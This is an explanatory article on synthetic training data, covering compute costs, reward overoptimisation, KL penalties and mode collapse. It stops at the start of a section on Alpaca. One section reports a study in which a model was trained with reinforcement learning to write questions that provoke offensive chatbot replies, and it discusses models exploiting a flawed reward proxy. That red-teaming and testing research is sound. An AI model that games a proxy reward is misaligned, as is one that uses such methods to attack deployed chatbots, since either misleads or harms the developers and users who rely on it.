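# Synthetic training data from prompted language models: compute cost, reward overoptimisation and mode collapse

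## How prompted data becomes a trained model, and where the costs arise

Synthetic data is training text, or labels on text, that a model rather than a person has produced. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers in current models) until its predictions fit the examples. Developers once relied on text from the web and on answers and ratings from paid annotators. Many now prompt one model to write the examples, have another model check them, and train on what passes. The pipeline is purely synthetic if people contribute only the prompts.

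Price explains much of the shift from human to synthetic data. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his book on post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), Nathan Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while the same judgement from a strong model costs less than one cent. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, add that some kinds of text are scarce and others can't be used for privacy reasons. Synthetic datasets have also grown. By Lambert's count, Alpaca, a 2023 set of 52,000 prompts, holds roughly 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, holds about 10 billion. Projects that rewrite web text now work at the scale of a trillion tokens. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive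 advantage.

A developer who saves money on annotators by using synthetic data spends some of it on computing. The trained model may also be worse in ways that the price per label doesn't reflect.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot for customer questions but has no transcripts to train it on. A developer writes a few examples by hand, such as a complaint about a parcel that never arrived and a good reply, puts them in a prompt, and asks a language model, called the generator, for more pairs in the same style. Self-Instruct and Stanford Alpaca, two early projects of this kind, both started from a small set of such seed examples, as Liu and colleagues describe.

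The generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs of the same prompt therefore give different pairs, but they are often similar. Of a hundred customer questions, half might easily be about late parcels.

The developer then filters the pairs. Ordinary code can remove badly formatted pairs and near-duplicates. For subtler problems, the developer uses a second model, which takes each pair and the shop's returns policy as input and outputs a score. This may be a general chat model with a grading prompt, or a reward model, which developers train specifically to score outputs as a substitute for human or other judgement.

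The developer then trains a student model on the question-answer pairs that were kept. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the student's parameters to make each answer more probable given its question. The student can be the generator itself or a smaller model that takes less compute to run. The cycle can then repeat, with the new student writing the next batch of questions and answers.

### Three uses of a score

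The simplest way to use a score is to set a threshold. A developer who keeps every pair that scores at least 8 out of 10 gets a minimum standard, as the scorer measures it, but can't predict how many examples will remain. The threshold also tilts the training set towards easy questions. If the generator seldom produces a good answer about customs duty, for example, most of those questions are dropped.

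Best-of-n instead samples a fixed number of answers, n, to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. Every question therefore stays in the dataset, including those for which all n answers are wrong. The method also works without any training on a live chatbot, which must then generate n answers for each one that a customer reads.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, without a separate dataset. The model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and a parameter update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, so each round samples from a model that earlier rounds have already changed. Best-of-n, by contrast, can only pick from n samples of the starting model. After enough rounds, reinforcement learning can produce text that the starting model would almost never have written. This makes the method attractive,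 but it also lets errors in the reward model do more harm.

### Counting the compute

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP in the forward pass for each token it reads or generates, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token. The extra 4N comes from the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. This pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer (*CWM*, 2025). Both rules appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, uses the same count.

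The rules leave out attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives its forward-pass compute as a further 2 × layers × context length × width per token, where width is the number of values representing each token inside the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this adds less than 1% to the estimate at a context of 500 tokens, but more than half at 32,768 tokens. The rule therefore suits short customer answers but undercounts the compute for long chains of reasoning. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) similarly describes 2N as a good approximation for large models, or for short contexts and small vocabularies.

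The compute needed for each kept sample depends on the filter's acceptance rate p, the share of samples that pass. Let E be the average number of samples the developer must draw to keep one. The developer always draws once, and with probability 1 − p that sample fails and the search starts again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If one sample in four passes, each kept sample requires an average of four generations and four scorings.

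In the shop example, the generator, scorer and student each have 8 billion parameters, and one pair in four passes. The developer wants 10,000 pairs and trains the student on them three times.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP for 10,000 kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 200 read and 300 written per sample | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Score | 500 read per sample | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Train, three passes | 300 per kept pair and pass | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |

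Generation and scoring together already take more compute than training. If only one pair in twenty passes, they rise to 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost nine-tenths of the total, while training compute is unchanged. The two rules also give a break-even point. If the generator and student each have N parameters, the student trains for one epoch and filtering takes no compute, generation takes 2N/p FLOP per kept token, where p is the fraction of samples that pass, and training takes 6N. Generation therefore takes more compute than training whenever fewer than a third of the samples pass.

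When filters run in sequence, their acceptance rates multiply, so three filters that each pass half of what reaches them keep one sample in eight. Running the least compute-intensive filters first saves compute because the others then have fewer samples to process. A duplicate filter's acceptance rate falls as the dataset grows, since each new question has more earlier questions to resemble. A generator that keeps producing questions about late parcels therefore uses more compute per accepted question, as well as reducing variety.

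In reinforcement learning, the developer usually trains on poor samples as well as good ones. Each token takes 2N FLOPs to generate, 2N for a reward model of the same size to read, and 6N to train on, for a total of 10N. Some methods also train a value model, which predicts the expected score. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the value model separately from the policy (the model in training) and the reward model. The paper also notes that a model can process a whole prompt in one forward pass but needs a further pass, in sequence, for every token it writes. Generation can therefore take up a larger share of the running time than of the FLOPs.

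### Proxy reward, gold reward and distance from the start

The shop's scorer gives high marks to answers that look polite and complete, but the shop wants answers that are correct and settle the customer's problem. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the score that represents what is really wanted. The two usually rise together, which makes the proxy useful. However, a warm and detailed reply that promises a refund the shop does not offer can get a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward after the gold reward has started to fall.

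Lambert's rule of thumb for where such gaps come from is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Averaging over many labels removes noise but not bias, so an optimiser that raises the score will also exploit the bias.

To study how the gold reward changes with optimisation, researchers need a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. The common choice is KL divergence, which measures how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. For each possible output, take the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old, then add up the results. The unit is the nat. Suppose the chatbot at first opens half its replies with an apology and half with the answer itself, and after training the split is 90 to 10:

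0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The order of the two models matters. Weighted by the old probabilities, the same change comes to 0.511 nats. If the new model always apologises, the figure is ln 2, about 0.693 nats, when weighted by the new probabilities, but infinite when weighted by the old ones, because the new model gives zero probability to something the old model did half the time.

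In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises a KL divergence weighted by the training data's probabilities. A student model therefore incurs a large penalty if it omits something common in the data, but this protects only what remains after filtering. In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence is usually weighted by the probabilities of the model being trained, so the model can stop producing a whole class of acceptable replies and incur only a modest, finite penalty.

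Developers use a KL penalty to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. Training then maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where the developer chooses β. In the example, suppose an apology earns a reward of 1 and a direct answer earns 0. With β = 0.455, the best split is 90% apologies to 10% direct answers, which yields 0.9 − 0.455 × 0.368 ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.50 for no change and 0.68 for constant apology. Halving β moves the best split to almost 99 to 1. Computing the penalty requires running a frozen copy of the starting model on each sampled answer to compare probabilities, which adds another 2N FLOP per token. The penalty applies equally to changes that help customers and changes that only raise the proxy reward.

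Best-of-n also shifts the output distribution, even though it changes no parameters. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the original distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. We can therefore compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning by their KL divergence.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

Writers often confuse mode collapse with model collapse. Mode collapse is the narrowing of one model's outputs to a few patterns even though many others would be acceptable. One test is to send the shop's chatbot the same request sixteen times and count the different answers. A single round of training can cause mode collapse, even without synthetic data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of a model's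 outputs.

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, over successive generations of models trained on earlier models' output. For example, a question about shipping a cello to Greenland might appear once in the first generation's data and never in the second's, so later generations couldn't learn it from the generated data. Lambert attributes such failures mostly to self-training on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and writes that developers can largely avoid them by mixing in human data, using several different teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering strongly.

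Either problem can occur without the other. A chatbot may give every customer the same apology and still have the whole returns policy in its parameters. A late model in a recursive chain may phrase its answers in many ways but no longer cover rare questions. The two problems can also reinforce each other, since a generator with narrow outputs produces a narrow dataset for training the next student model.

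### How to measure variety

The oldest of the common measures counts shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, rates how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each sample against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means low variety. Scores depend heavily on settings such as the maximum run length. In *Texygen* (2018), which introduced the measure, one baseline model scored 0.916 with runs of up to two words and 0.408 with runs of up to five. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out that Self-BLEU is impractical for large collections because computing time grows with the square of the number of samples.

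The main weakness of measuring diversity by word overlap is that paraphrases of the same idea can count as diverse. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowd workers write sets of replies with either varied or uniform content, and encouraged varied wording in both. One uniform set answered a question about the first 20 minutes of a show with "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Measures based on runs of words did poorly at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Tevet and Berant also found that temperature, the usual setting for making a generator's output more random, mostly changes form rather than content, so a developer who raises it may reduce word overlap but gain few new ideas. Garbled text can also score as diverse, because nonsense overlaps with very little. *Evaluating the Evaluation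 of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of word-based measures can fall below 40% on low-quality output. Some papers, such as the survey *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024), treat a high Self-BLEU as a sign of possible mode collapse, but *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work in which Self-BLEU did badly at detecting it.

Sentence embeddings measure differences in meaning more closely. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together, and the developer averages the distance over all pairs. Paraphrases therefore count as near-identical. However, the average levels off as the number of kinds of answer grows. If answers of the same kind are at distance 0 and unrelated answers are at distance 1, a large sample with two equally common, unrelated kinds averages 0.5. Four kinds give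 0.75, eight give 0.875 and sixteen give 0.94, so losing half of sixteen kinds lowers the average by only about 0.06.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without that ceiling. It borrows from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population gives an effective number of species. For n samples, build the n × n table of similarities between every pair, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues of this table add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate groups. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

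Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For sixteen answers, the score ranges from 1 if all are copies to 16 if all are unrelated. If the shop's replies fall into two unrelated types, an even split scores 2 and a 90 to 10 split scores 1.38. This drop matches the KL figure above, since a move of 0.368 nats from an even split divides the effective number by exp(0.368), or 1.44. Karouzos and colleagues found that sixteen answers from Olmo 3, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and 1.8 after.

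The Vendi score is not very sensitive to rare items. If one answer in a hundred is of a second type, the score is 1.06, and losing that type completely only lowers it to 1. This matters because model collapse begins with rare content. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that weight rare items more heavily, and others that are more sensitive to duplicates. The score also doesn't measure quality. A chatbot that invents sixteen different returns policies scores very well, so Friedman and Dieng advise using a separate measure of quality alongside it.

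Measurements of diversity also depend on the embedding model. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built sets of 10,000 items, varying one thing at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each of 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, average pairwise distance reached only about half the rank correlation it had on simulated data, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score averaged 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network of links between texts. Some results changed with a different embedding model, and one that captures style could not detect variety of meaning at all. The ranking may also not hold for chatbot answers, which differ from single encyclopaedia sentences.

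Human raters were clearly better at judging the variety of a set of replies than every automatic measure that Tevet and Berant tried in 2020. However, the raters struggled with sets of more than ten replies and tended to rate a set as less varied when its quality was poor.

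## Writing test questions for a chatbot: prompting against reward training

Before releasing a chatbot, developers look for inputs that make it misbehave, which is called red teaming. People can write the test questions, but the cost of paying them limits the number and variety of questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the questions instead. The experiment, done at the AI company DeepMind, used models that are now old, but it is still useful because it applied prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same task, starting from the same model. This makes it easy to compare how much compute each method needs.

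The chatbot under test was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, given a hand-written prompt. The question generator was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The chatbot answered each question, and a classifier with 1.4 billion parameters estimated the probability that the reply was offensive. Perez and colleagues had trained this classifier on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a dataset of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. Below, a "hit" is a question whose reply the classifier judged offensive.

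### Four ways to write a question

Perez and colleagues began with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model an instruction but no examples. They used a one-line prompt for a list of questions to ask someone, with no mention of offence. They cut each output at the first question mark and discarded repeats until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

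For few-shot prompting, the prompt for each new question included five of the zero-shot questions as examples. The selection was random but favoured questions that had drawn offensive replies. A question that the classifier had scored at 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one scored at 0.1. The hit rate doubled to 7.7% with no change to the model's parameters.

For supervised fine-tuning, Perez and colleagues trained Gopher on nine-tenths of the zero-shot hits, about 16,600 questions, and stopped after one pass through the data to preserve variety. The hit rate rose slightly further, to 8.7%.

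Reinforcement learning started from this fine-tuned model. The model wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and the reward was −ln(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. The reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so it still rose a lot as the classifier became more certain. A KL penalty discouraged movement away from the fine-tuned model. Perez and colleagues tried three penalty strengths, set by a weight α, and the weakest penalty gave a hit rate of 42.3%.

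| Source of questions | Hit rate | Questions per hit | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 3.7% | 27 | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 13 | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 11 | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 7.2 | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 3.6 | 79.3 | 33.3% |
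| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 2.4 | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 8.5 | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU here runs from 0 to 100. It measures overlap in wording and has the weaknesses described in the previous section. However, the other word-based measures that Perez and colleagues tried ranked Gopher's six sets of questions in the same order.

### What the higher hit rate cost

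Few-shot prompting doubled the hit rate and lost little variety. Fine-tuning lost somewhat more, and Olmo 3 later showed on a larger scale that fine-tuning data can reduce variety. Reinforcement learning lost variety abruptly. The share of distinct three-word runs fell from 60.5% at α = 0.4 to 33.3% at α = 0.35. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A very similar question appears among the zero-shot hits, so reinforcement learning had amplified a pattern that prompting had already produced.

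A developer who wants to find different faults gains little from repeated questions about invisibility. If questions with and without the word succeeded equally often, the developer would need about eleven questions to get a hit without it (1 ÷ (0.423 × 0.22)), the same as with the fine-tuned model. The true figure is probably higher, since training favoured the word because it worked.

The number of questions per hit also leaves out the compute needed to reach that rate. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, which had learned from the zero-shot hits, so Perez and colleagues had to generate the 500,000 questions first. A developer who needed 18,444 hits would already have had them. Reinforcement learning could save compute only on later hits, by about 25 questions per hit, and those savings would have to exceed the compute used in the training run before there was any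 net saving. A smaller zero-shot pool might have been enough, which would reduce the compute needed up front.

Fine-tuning added little compute compared with generation. By the rules in the previous section, 27 attempts take 54N FLOP for each token of a successful question, while one pass of training takes 6N. Generating the chatbot's replies takes still more compute. Scoring took very little because the classifier was 200 times smaller than the chatbot.

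Each reinforcement learning step also needed a new reply from the 280-billion-parameter chatbot. To save memory, Perez and colleagues froze the first 64 of the generator's 80 layers. The backward pass then covered only a fifth of the layers, which cut the generator's training compute from 6N to about 2.8N FLOP per token.

Prompting also saved compute because developers could reuse the questions it produced or change the prompt to get different ones. Perez and colleagues searched the replies to the same 500,000 questions for text copied from Gopher's training data, and found 1,709 replies with at least 13 consecutive copied words. They then changed the prompt to generate questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. Finding a new prompt usually took a few minutes. A generator trained to provoke offensive replies would have needed a new reward and another training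 run to target phone numbers instead.

The generator could also be much smaller. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, prompted with examples chosen almost entirely from the highest-scoring questions, reached a hit rate of 13.4%. The large model reached 13.9% after reinforcement learning at α = 0.4, but only 60.5% of its three-word runs were distinct, compared with 79.1% of the small model's. The small model also used a fortieth of the compute per token. However, the classifier judged 36.1% of the small model's questions offensive in themselves, compared with 13.5% of the large model's.

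The same classifier supplied the reward in reinforcement learning and measured all these hit rates. The reward was therefore a proxy for offensiveness, and some of the rise to 42.3% may come from replies that a person would not mind. For example, the classifier flagged 46.3% of the replies containing the word "invisibility", and the published examples are fairly mild, such as wanting to get away with things. Perez and colleagues recommend using a flawed classifier only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

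### Comparison with questions written by people

The human-written questions in BAD drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time and had a Self-BLEU of 48.5. Questions from reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 came close on both measures. The fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the human questions on both, so anyone who already had those questions would gain little from it on these measures.

This comparison is biased towards reinforcement learning, because the people who wrote the BAD questions had been talking to other chatbots, while the generator trained against this one. The human and generated questions also differed. The classifier judged 35.6% of the human questions offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19.5% after reinforcement learning. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies from the chatbot, 37 never occur in BAD.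 Perez and colleagues conclude that generated questions complement human ones.

### Why training on a reward narrows the output

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain the narrowing by considering what a perfectly trained model would do. If the only aim is the highest average reward, any probability on a lower-scoring output brings the average down, so the best model puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward and a model that had tried every possible output, so better scoring or more exploration can't remove it.

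A KL penalty changes the best solution. Let π_ref be the starting model and R(y) the reward for output y. With a penalty of strength β, the best model is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write out the objective for any model π and collect the terms:

E[R(y) − β ln π(y) + β ln π_ref(y)] = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β ln Z

The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Training with a KL penalty therefore moves the model towards a fixed target distribution. The developer chooses this target, perhaps without realising it, by setting the reward, the starting model and β.

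When we compare two outputs, Z cancels, so their odds in the target are their starting odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). The table gives this multiplier.

| Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Suppose two replies to a customer are equally likely at the start, and the scorer gives one 0.9 and the other 0.8. At β = 0.1, the target distribution makes the first reply 2.7 times as likely as the second, so customers would still see both. At β = 0.01, the first is about 22,000 times as likely, so the second would almost never appear, even though the 0.1 gap in score may reflect only a bias in the scorer.

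If two replies have equal rewards, the multiplier is 1 whatever the penalty strength β. If one reply starts out 15 times as likely as the other, it is still 15 times as likely in the target.

Perez and colleagues used a loss of α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the reward loss. Dividing by 1 − α gives β = α/(1 − α), so their α settings of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3 correspond to β of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. With their reward, exp(R/β) equals (1 − r) to the power −1/β. The probability of a question that the classifier reliably scores at 0.9 therefore rises, relative to that of one scored at 0.1, by a factor of 27 at α = 0.4, 59 at α = 0.35 and 168 at α = 0.3. These factors are approximate because the method also adjusted the scale of its reward predictions during training.

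Factors this large can make a rare pattern dominant. Suppose that 2% of the starting model's questions follow one pattern, and that the factors above multiply the pattern's odds. Its share of the target is then 36% at α = 0.4, 55% at α = 0.35 and 77% at α = 0.3. A modest change in α could therefore turn a varied set of questions into one mostly about invisibility. A stronger penalty may also have worked partly by slowing training, since KL penalties can act like early stopping.

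### Whether the target has already collapsed

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping the fluency and diversity of the original model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, but argue that at common settings the target itself has little variety, so a model that collapses may be optimising the objective correctly. The paper later appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026).

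They point to two causes, both visible in the table above. First, when β is small (they describe 0.001 as common), tiny differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. Second, when rewards are equal, as in mathematics problems where every correct answer scores 1, the target distribution keeps any imbalance in the starting model. Replacing the usual KL divergence with one weighted by the starting model's probabilities removes neither problem, although many developers expect that version to preserve more variety.

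The strength of this conclusion depends on what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. A target that keeps the starting model's 15 to 1 ratio between two good replies fails this test, but so does the starting model. The penalty has then preserved the existing variety, as Korbak and colleagues say it should. The problem is more serious when β is small and rewards are unequal, because the target is then much narrower than the starting model.

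Between these cases, β determines whether the model is more likely to produce a common good output or a rarer, better one. The two are equally likely in the target distribution when the reward gap equals β times the difference between their starting log-probabilities. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and starting log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so they should be equally likely at β = 0.13. After training, the common output was more likely at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

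Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), uses this condition to make all good outputs equally likely. The developer sets a threshold for a good output and picks an anchor z, the good output in the current batch that the starting model finds most probable. Each good output y then receives the reward

R(z) + β · (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

and outputs below the threshold keep their original reward. Take two correct replies with a reward of 1 each, starting probabilities of 45% and 5%, and β = 0.1. The common reply keeps its reward of 1, and the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. That extra 0.22 exactly cancels the ninefold head start. MARA needs almost no extra compute, because the KL penalty already requires the starting model's probabilities.

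GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with 1 or 2 at random. Either number, correctly formatted, earned a reward of 1. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often and still learned the format.

The results on open-ended questions are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real chat requests and counted how many functionally different answers it gave. The count was 4.01 before training and 3.88 after ordinary reinforcement learning. With MARA it was 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the form of the KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the second is a convincing improvement. MARA also raised the score from a reward model not used in training, from 1.28 to 1.45 and 1.60. However, diversity measured with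 sentence embeddings fell with every method, from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193.

In a third test on designing drug molecules, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the established method REINVENT at the lower of two quality thresholds, and 11–12% more at the higher one. Broader measures of structural variety hardly changed.

MARA also relies heavily on the scorer. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA in effect relaxes the KL penalty for high-reward outputs. If the scorer wrongly passes a garbled question, the target distribution gives that question the same probability as a natural one. For a developer with an imperfect classifier, as in the DeepMind experiment, this removes some of the protection the penalty provides.

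### How training itself can favour one answer

The runs with the numbers 1 and 2 don't quite fit GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target keeps the starting model's odds between them. The starting model gave 1 the higher probability, and most of the collapsed runs settled on 1. If the starting odds were extreme, the target would also heavily favour 1, which would explain those runs. But the target can't explain a run that settles on 2 or the loss of an answer that started out reasonably common, so some of the narrowing must come from how training moves towards the target.

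Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that could do this. The model learns only from outputs that it samples, so a common answer receives more updates than a rare one. In their idealised version of training without a KL penalty, the probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ of two answers change according to

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

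where a, the advantage, is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose that a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. The first receives a push of 0.06 and the second a push of only 0.03. The more common answer pulls further ahead although the two are equally good.

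Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the odds grow exponentially, but in this example they grow much more slowly. As the wrong answer disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages shrink towards zero. Solving the equations for these three answers shows that the odds between the two correct ones eventually grow only with the square root of training time. If there is no wrong answer to begin with, the odds don't change at all. The loop does exist, but with equal rewards it may take a very long time to eliminate an answer.

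Their proof also covers only the average reward. They write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective is still the average reward, but a KL penalty changes the objective, and the best solution then keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could give. Their more cautious statement, that a penalty "merely opposes" the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning, fits the evidence better.

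A small penalty has little effect. At β = 0.01, an answer whose odds have fallen to a thousandth of their starting value gains an advantage of only 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training also estimates the penalty from the model's own samples, so it seldom corrects the odds of an answer that has almost stopped appearing, and a run of chance samples can push the model to one answer even though the exact target contains two.

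A KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee variety. Every output the starting model could produce has a probability above zero in the target, since exp(R/β) is never zero, but when the odds between two outputs are 10⁴³ to 1, no one will ever sample the less likely one. A real training run may not even reach the target.

Penalties still help. In the DeepMind experiment, the strongest penalty gave a Self-BLEU of 51.8 and the weakest gave 84.4. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reports a benefit from a related term, an entropy bonus that rewards a model for spreading its probability widely. In that paper, one model writes plausible but wrong reasoning steps, and a reward model learns to catch them. Removing the bonus lowered the average accuracy of a solver guided by the reward model from 85.2% to 80.9%. This suggests that the bonus made training more effective, though accuracy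 does not measure variety.

### Other ways to keep several good answers

Sinha and colleagues propose to break the feedback loop with inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it. If two answers earn the same original reward but one appears half as often, its scaled reward is twice as large, so training reinforces both equally overall. In the idealised setting, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward. The method estimates probabilities by counting answers within a group of samples, and sets a minimum probability so that a very rare answer can't receive an enormous reward.

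The test used HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles that each have several valid solutions, and measured the share of all valid solutions that a trained model produced. The comparison method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each sample against others for the same prompt. Every method in the test used a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

| Puzzle type | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
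|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on open-ended chat, but the puzzles suit the method because a program can tell whether two solutions are the same. In a group of sixteen free-form questions, all sixteen would probably be worded differently, so each would have an estimated probability of one-sixteenth and the scaling would change nothing. A developer would first need a way to detect that many of the questions are about invisibility. The results also depend on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of four samples gave only 17.6%, and at the best minimum probability, doubling the group from sixteen to thirty-two reduced the share from 43.9% to 25.6%. Sinha and colleagues add that the method does not directly apply to actor-critic training, which relies on a learned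 prediction of the reward. Perez and colleagues used this kind of training.

A target proportional to reward can also give most of the probability to mediocre outputs if there are many of them. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand poor answers have 0.01 each, the excellent one gets only 9% of the probability. The exponential in the KL-regularised target can suppress the poor answers, but it also suppresses good answers with slightly lower rewards.

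Generative flow networks likewise aim to sample outcomes in proportion to reward, and FlowRL adapts the idea to language models. In the HypoSpace tests, FlowRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three puzzle types and only slightly better on the third, so a diverse target was not enough on its own. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to answer in several roles, which the prompt identifies only by number, and rewards answers for being different if they are good enough. A developer can collect varied answers by running the same request under each role, or leave the role out to get a single ordinary answer.

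Filtering also matches a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues point out that discarding unacceptable samples leaves the relative odds of all the others unchanged. The 18,444 zero-shot hits are a sample filtered in this way. Of all the ways to produce only hits, filtering changes the distribution of question-reply pairs the least. The change is ln 27, or 3.3 nats. However, filtering requires generating about 26 failed questions for every hit.

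Fine-tuning on filtered samples is meant to build the same target into the model's parameters, so that later hits need fewer attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues describe several existing methods this way. The DeepMind experiment fine-tuned the model in one cautious pass over questions that had all drawn offensive replies, but only 8.7% of the fine-tuned model's own questions drew one.

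## Alpaca and the price of fine-tuning on prompted examples

In the DeepMind experiment, fine-tuning on generated questions hardly beat a better prompt. *Alpaca*, released in March 2023, was much stronger evidence for fine-tuning. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them. The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 blind. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The data and training together cost less than $600.

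### The Self-Instruct recipe

Alpaca used a simplified version of the method in *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). *Self-Instruct* used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to generate training examples and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

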